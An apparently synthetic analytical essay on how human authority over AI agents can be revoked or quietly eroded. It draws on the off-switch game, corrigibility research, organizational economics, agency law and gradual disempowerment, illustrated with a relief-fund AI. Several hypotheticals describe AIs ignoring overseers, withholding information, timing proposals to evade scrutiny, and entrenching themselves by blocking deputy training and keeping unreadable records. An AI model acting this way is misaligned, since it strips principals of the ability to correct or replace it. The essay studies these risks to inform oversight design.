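The conditions are hard to apply because both vigilance and caution refer to what is really good for the person. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that is guaranteed to produce a shutdown-instructable AI if one exists. Used directly, the algorithm requires the person's true utility function, and anyone who had that could build an AI to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions. The relief fund's director could estimate caution by asking what would happen if the AI stopped on any given day. Vigilance with certainty would be much harder to establish, because she must never miss a case that she had the information to spot.

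### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when an AI would choose to leave its off-switch working. A robot considering an action can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether the action would be good for her.

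Suppose the relief-fund AI plans a payment that is worth +1 to the charity with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the AI waits for a director who never makes mistakes, she allows the payment when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

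0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

Waiting is therefore better than paying at once as long as her error rate is below 0.4. In general, if the payment is more likely to be good than bad, the AI waits when the director is wrong less often than it would be itself:

| Chance that the payment is good | Value of paying at once | Value of waiting if the director errs 10% of the time | The AI waits if her error rate is below |
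|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting, and strictly prefers to wait if the action could be either good or bad. They also describe a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The incentive to wait then weakens as the robot grows more certain or the human less reliable, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion. Acting without permission is sometimes right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an AI that is 95 per cent certain when it shouldn't be will disregard a competent director in the same way.

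The robot's incentive to wait depends on treating the human's decision as evidence. If the director stopped payments at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of 0.2, and the AI would never prefer it to paying at once. An agent in an ordinary MDP can ignore uncertainty about its reward because it cannot learn more about that reward. This helps explain why the off-switch game gives a more reassuring result than the theorems about POWER, where each agent knows its goal and has nothing to learn about it from people.

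Still, the off-switch in this game doesn't make the AI's authority revocable under the criterion. The robot can always act at once, so the human's ability to stop it depends on its decision to wait. An error rate of 0.1 gives the relief-fund AI a good reason to wait for the director, but she has no strategy that works whatever it does. The difference is clearest with three AIs:

| Relief-fund AI | Revocable within k steps | Obedient | Defers by choice |
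|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the only key and returns the fund on request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would refuse a request, but the bank can remove it from the account anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holds the only key and would refuse a request | No | No | No |

In Carey and Everitt's model, an AI can count as obedient either because it chooses to shut down when told to or because the person's command shuts it down directly. The difference matters if the AI might change. Retraining or a forged instruction could quickly make the first kind of AI stop complying, but the person could still shut down the second kind whatever its policy.

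Designers can work separately on the AI's willingness to accept revocation. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, constructs goals that give an AI no reason to resist updates. Its method replaces the usual training signal with an estimate of how well each action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected updates. In tests with navigation puzzles and with language models that wrote code, the trained systems accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when no updates came. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small, and a bank that can act without the AI's cooperation remains just as valuable.

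### When a withdrawal is complete

The k in the criterion implies a moment at which revocation has happened, but an AI with several tasks under way may not lose its authority at one moment. Suppose the director withdraws the mandate on Monday. The AI's program stops and its password no longer works. But the AI had already arranged a payment for Thursday, reserved a builder and appointed a purchasing agent with its own password. Zhu and Wang (2026) study this problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* and argue that an accepted cancellation, a stopped program and a revoked password each prove something narrower than the end of the AI's authority.

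Zhu and Wang consider the withdrawal complete when nothing that depends on the old grant can still take effect and someone has accounted for everything that already did. This doesn't include undoing earlier payments. The charity first has to stop anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. Then each place where the AI's actions take effect, such as the bank, has to separately block orders that rely on that grant. Finally, someone has to trace whatever was in transit, because the AI's outbox and the bank's inbox may both be empty when someone checks them, while an order is on its way from one to the other.

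In a small set of tests, Zhu and Wang compared ways of stopping a system that had already scheduled an action. The action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only retired the original grant. It failed in two runs that also placed a barrier at the point where the action would take effect. Zhu and Wang wrote the tests for their own method, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of how often it occurs.

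POWER is a poor guide to this kind of completeness. If Thursday's payment will go to project C and the AI can no longer change it, the AI has only one possible outcome, so its POWER is already 1/2 on Monday. Under the criterion, the grant would count as revoked even though the payment will still be made. If the AI could still cancel the payment, its POWER would be 2/3, which would at least show that the outcome was not settled. A charity therefore needs to check separately that no action under the old grant is pending.

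Withdrawing too much authority is also a mistake. The purchasing agent may work for a second charity under a separate grant, and shutting it down would stop that charity's work as well. Zhu and Wang's method lets such an agent continue if its work has enough support from another valid grant and someone has formally switched it to that grant. Without the switch, the agent could finish the first charity's cancelled orders while appearing to work for the second. The survey in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, which also keeps a shared agent's access while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

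Sometimes nobody can tell whether the withdrawal is complete. A foreign supplier may not answer, or may keep no record of what it has accepted. Zhu and Wang therefore allow three results: complete, not complete, and indeterminate. An indeterminate result doesn't become complete just because time passes, so a director who has heard nothing from the supplier for a month still doesn't know that the order is cancelled.

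Revocability is harder to judge when the AI can copy itself. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, notes that stopping one instance doesn't stop the others. He recommends keeping authority outside the part of the system that adapts and making it independently revocable, but he has tested neither this design nor shutdown under copying. If every copy of the relief-fund AI has to use the charity's account at the same bank, the bank can stop them all with a single block, but if each copy has received its own money, the director has to find every copy to stop them.

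## How revocable authority can become lasting control

Even if a director could track down every copy of an AI, she may never decide to stop it. Suppose the charity keeps the fund in its own account, gets daily statements and can cancel any payment within three days, so the grant meets the revocability criterion throughout. Five years later, the director no longer understands the payments, the human treasurer has retired, the charity has trained nobody to take over, and the board has stopped discussing the arrangement. The AI has seized nothing, and its authority is still revocable. But if only a scandal could now bring the charity to withdraw the fund, the board can learn little about who runs the fund from the fact that the authority is revocable.

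### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one party can hold formal authority, the right to decide, while another holds real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them.

In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project to carry out. The projects seem alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and with probability e, the agent does. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she approves. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

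The agent therefore decides in (1 − E) × e of all cases. Suppose the relief fund's director is informed with probability E = 0.1 and the AI with probability e = 0.9. The director decides 10 per cent of cases. The AI decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, though she has the right to overrule it in all of them. In the other 9 per cent, neither is informed and the fund pays for nothing.

She has a good reason to approve the AI's proposal. Let α be the share of her best possible result that she can expect from the AI's favourite project. If α is 0.8, approving gives her 0.8 and refusing gives her 0. She would still approve if α were 0.1, so an AI can have nearly all the real authority even when its interests barely overlap with hers. This assumes that the AI's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would do harm, an uninformed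 principal can use her veto to demand proof that a proposal is harmless, provided she can check the proof.

How much the director knows depends partly on how good the AI is. The better informed the AI, the less she gains by investigating for herself. Suppose her best result is worth 1, α is 0.8, and the marginal cost of raising her chance of being informed to E is 2.8E. If the AI's own chance depends only on its competence, she does best to choose these levels:

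| Chance that the AI is informed | Chance that the director is informed | Share of cases the AI decides | Director's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 39% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 81% | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 92% | 0.80 |

As the AI improves, the director learns less and is better off. Nobody has misled her, and seeing the table wouldn't change her mind, so her loss of knowledge isn't simple negligence.

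Urgency and overload can also weaken a principal's control. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, as decisions about relief payments usually are. In their model, the best-run organization overloads its superiors, because a superior with too many subordinates can't interfere enough to discourage them.

The AI may also have a reason to keep the director uninformed. Suppose it knows something that would make her investigation easier. If it tells her, she will choose her own favourite more often, which gives the AI some fraction β (beta) of its own best result. If she stays uninformed, the AI gets its best result with probability e. Sharing therefore benefits the AI only if β is greater than e. An AI with a β of 0.8 and an e of 0.9 does better by staying silent, unless it values honesty for its own sake. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that an agent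 with a proposal its principal would dislike might submit it late, so that she has less time to check. (A late proposal could make her suspicious, and they leave the full analysis to others.)

### Counting how often people overrule an AI

A charity could try to measure real authority by counting how often the director overrules the AI. Aghion and Tirole list this as one possible measure, but warn that agents who expect a refusal may not make the proposal.

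The count is ambiguous even if the AI always proposes its favourite. Suppose the director overrules a proposal whenever she is informed and would have chosen something else. The overruling rate is then the chance that she is informed multiplied by the chance that they disagree:

| Director is informed | AI's proposal matches her own choice | She overrules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 80% of the time | 2% of proposals |
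| Always | 98% of the time | 2% of proposals |
| Always | 80% of the time | 20% of proposals |

A rate of 2 per cent could mean that the AI nearly always does what the director would have done, or that she seldom knows enough to object. To find out, the charity could thoroughly investigate a random sample of 200 proposals. The director would expect to disagree with about 4 of them in the first case and about 40 in the second. The AI must not be able to predict which proposals will be sampled, or it could save the ones she would object to for when they won't be investigated.

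### Decision rights on loan

Sometimes a principal knows exactly how much a decision will hurt her and still lets it stand. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume that a principal can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays with her, no contract can transfer it, and she can take back any decision rights she delegates. She can promise not to overrule the subordinate, but the promise holds only while the continuing relationship is worth more to her than what she would gain by breaking the promise.

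For a simple version of this condition, suppose that keeping the promise is worth v a month to the director, starting next month, and that overruling the AI once would end this benefit for good. She keeps the promise if her gain from overruling is no more than

v × γ/(1 − γ)

If v is $1,000 and γ is 0.9, she accepts any single decision that costs her up to $9,000. If the relationship becomes five times as valuable, that limit rises to $45,000. She can still call in the loan at any time, but she has less reason to as the relationship becomes more valuable.

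This mechanism may be weaker for AIs than for people. A boss usually promises not to interfere because a human subordinate works harder when their decisions won't be overturned, and an AI might work equally well without the promise. But other people may still rely on it. If builders hire crews as soon as the AI approves a project, they will stop doing so once the director has cancelled a few approvals, and the charity will wait longer for its wells.

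### The cost of dismissal

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent can act without approval and the principal can reverse its decisions, but loses something by doing so. She reverses a decision only when she would lose more by letting it stand. Likewise, a principal who would lose c by dismissing an AI will tolerate any misuse from which she expects to lose less than c.

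Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, build a model of organizations around this limit. If an agent disobeys a principal's order, she can only replace it with another agent, which may or may not share her preferences. She will dismiss the agent only if replacing it costs less than the value of having the work done her way, multiplied by the chance that the replacement would do it that way. If having the work done her way is worth $100,000 and that chance is 0.6, she dismisses the agent when a replacement costs less than $60,000. At $70,000, the threat of dismissal is empty, and she does better to leave the decision to the agent from the start. The paper compares her to a university dean who can't easily dismiss tenured professors and so lets them teach as they like.

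Marino and colleagues also analysed a national survey of organizations from 1996–97 and 2002 and found that workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace. This fits the model, but it is a correlation among human workers, and those who are costly to replace may also be the ones whose judgement employers trust.

The threat of dismissal also works only if the agent minds being dismissed. In the model, an agent whose preferences conflict with the principal's may obey at first to keep its job, then do as it likes in the final period, when the principal can no longer punish it. An AI that cares enough about its post to be disciplined this way also has a motive to make its dismissal damaging to the principal.

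Suppose the relief fund pays out $2 million a year. As the charity comes to depend on the AI, c might grow as follows:

| Stage | Finding and training a replacement | Losses during the changeover | c | c as a share of the yearly fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 1% |
| After two years, when the treasurer has retired | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| After five years, when builders and records depend on the AI | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 | 20% |

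A board that looks only one year ahead will tolerate the misuse of up to a fifth of the fund in the sixth year, and might do the same in the seventh. A board that plans further ahead will tolerate less. If the same misuse would recur every year, γ is 0.9, and a replacement would be honest, the total loss is worth ten times the yearly amount, so this board would accept up to $40,000 a year. That is a tenth of the short-sighted board's limit, but still twenty times what the far-sighted board would have accepted in the first month.

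The AI's POWER can grow with c. Suppose paying for project C would be a misuse that costs the charity $50,000. In the first month, the director would stop the payment and dismiss the AI, so the AI could end up only in A, B, N or G, and its POWER would be 4/5. After two years, she would let the payment through, so the AI could also end up in C, and its POWER would be 5/6. The account, the mandate and her legal rights are unchanged, and she could still reduce the AI's POWER to 1/2 if she were willing to pay c.

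The revocability criterion omits that price. One could add it by counting authority as revocable within k steps only if revoking it costs the principal no more than a stated amount. If the charity set the limit at $50,000, the grant would meet the criterion in the first month but not after two years. Someone would then have to estimate c regularly, and the estimate should not come from the AI.

### Letting dependence grow and causing it

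In a hypothetical example, three charities each employ an AI, and after five years c is $400,000 at all of them. The first AI did excellent work and kept clear handover notes, but its charity closed the finance department. The second wrote no handover notes because nobody asked for them. The third persuaded its board that training a deputy treasurer was a waste of money, and kept the builders' records in a format only it could read.

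The third AI was plainly seeking power. It has acquired control in the sense used here, because it made its post secure itself and nobody granted it that security. The other two are harder to judge. If handover notes would have kept c below $50,000, the second AI's POWER is 5/6 without them and would have been 4/5 with them, so leaving them out was POWER-seeking relative to writing them.

By the same reasoning, good work is POWER-seeking relative to bad work, because a charity loses more when it dismisses a good administrator. An AI could then avoid being classed as power-seeking by doing mediocre work. Carlsmith's definition avoids this result because it covers only an AI that is actively trying to gain or keep power, but to apply it, the charity would have to work out why the second AI wrote no notes.

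A more practical test is whether the AI passed up an equally good way of doing the task that would have left it easier to replace. The first AI passes because it wrote the notes and could not have made itself easier to replace without doing worse work. The third fails, and so does the second if writing notes would have taken it a few seconds. The second might pass if writing them would have delayed relief during a flood. The charity could settle the matter in advance by requiring the notes in the mandate, so that leaving them out would be a breach.

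Whatever we conclude about the AIs, each of the three charities would lose $400,000 by dismissing its own.

### How agency law separates revocable from irrevocable power

The law has rules for when a principal loses the right to withdraw authority. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of United States law, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Under section 3.10, the principal can end the agent's authority by notifying the agent, even after agreeing not to end it. Williston writes in *The Law of Contracts* that a principal who breaks such an agreement owes damages. A promise not to revoke therefore raises c but does not make the authority irrevocable. If the charity promised the AI's supplier a five-year term and would owe $90,000 for ending it early, c goes up by $90,000.

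Section 3.12 describes an exception, called a power given as security. The person who creates this power can't revoke it unless the parties agreed otherwise. It resembles ordinary authority, but the holder has it for their own benefit or a third person's. It exists to protect someone's title to property or to secure a duty, such as repaying a loan. Its creator must grant it when the duty or title arises, or in return for something of value.

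Lawyers traditionally call such a power "coupled with an interest". The classic case is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1823. By the Court's account, Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt in January 1820. He offered a mortgage on his share of a ship, the *Nereus*, but a lawyer advised the two men that a power of attorney allowing Hunt to sell the share would be equally effective and would avoid changing the ship's papers. In March, Hunt lent him another $700 on similar terms, secured on a second ship. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid only $200, and the administrators of his estate forbade Hunt to sell.

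Chief Justice John Marshall held that Rousmanier could not have revoked the power during his life, because it was security for a debt, but that it ended when he died. It would have survived him only if it had been coupled with an interest in the ships themselves, and Hunt had an interest only in the money from selling them. Marshall reasoned that an agent sells in the principal's name, which nobody can do after the principal dies. Someone who holds an interest in the ships has become a principal himself and sells in his own name.

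Under the Restatement's rule, which is more favorable to lenders, a power given as security continues after its creator's death if the duty it secures also continues. Hunt's power would therefore probably have survived.

| Event | Ordinary authority | Hunt's power in 1823 | Power given as security in the Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who gave it revokes it | Ends | Continues | Continues, unless otherwise agreed |
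| That person dies | Ends once the agent knows | Ends | Continues if the secured duty does |
| The borrower repays the debt | Not applicable | Ends | Ends |

Revocable authority therefore becomes irrevocable power only through a new agreement, not through the passage of time, the agent's skill or the principal's dependence. After twenty years, the relief-fund charity has the same legal right to dismiss its AI as on the first day. But suppose the supplier lends the charity $200,000, and in return the charity lets the supplier use the AI to collect any missed repayment from the fund. The charity can't cancel that power until it has repaid the loan, though it can still end the AI's authority over the rest of the fund.

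Who benefits from a power is central to this legal test but is not part of POWER or the revocability criterion. The law also keeps irrevocable power fairly manageable for the charity, which has to agree to it, knows when it began, and can end it by paying a known debt. Growing dependence on the AI may begin without a board decision, and the charity can't end it by paying the AI. A court would uphold the director's right to dismiss the AI after five years, but the charity would still lose the $400,000.

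### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control through dependence on AI, even if no AI tried to take power. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people entirely. If AIs do the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses in one area then make others worse, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.

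Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives this process. A charity could keep c low by paying a deputy treasurer $60,000 a year to stay in practice, but that is 3 per cent of a $2 million fund, and donors may prefer a rival that spends the money on wells. Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that insist on close human oversight to lose out in this way. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. A charity's cost of dismissing its AI then depends on other employers' choices as well as its own.

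Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich through investments or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In the absolute case, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider the outcome "effectively irreversible" and think it could lead to human extinction.

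The argument is more convincing about how the process could start than about why nobody could reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A sceptic could reply that a great deal of work was automated in that period, and workers found other things to do each time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking and leave them no other work to move into. That is possible, but it is a forecast about AI that the historical figures can't confirm.

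The 2026 review of evidence on loss of control set passive loss of control aside because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from, which is a reason to worry less about this process. If the AIs would hand back their work on request, people could in principle retrain, pay the cost and take over again. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that whoever went first would lose out to competitors, and that a government able to coordinate everyone might itself depend on AI by then. These problems would make recovery harder, but not necessarily impossible.

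People could also use AI to stay informed. In the earlier example, suppose an auditing AI lowered the director's marginal cost of investigating from 2.8E to E. She would then choose to be informed 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, and the relief-fund AI would decide 65 per cent of cases instead of 81. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight can keep up, because AIs will work too fast and on too large a scale. The director would also have to trust the auditor, which might be as hard for her to replace as the relief-fund AI.

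Checking grants one at a time could miss the process, even if it is reversible. Suppose a hundred charities use AI administrators and only ten unemployed human treasurers in the country could replace them. Each director can truthfully tell her board that she could hire a replacement within a month. But if all hundred directors lost confidence in their AIs in the same month, ninety would find nobody to hire.
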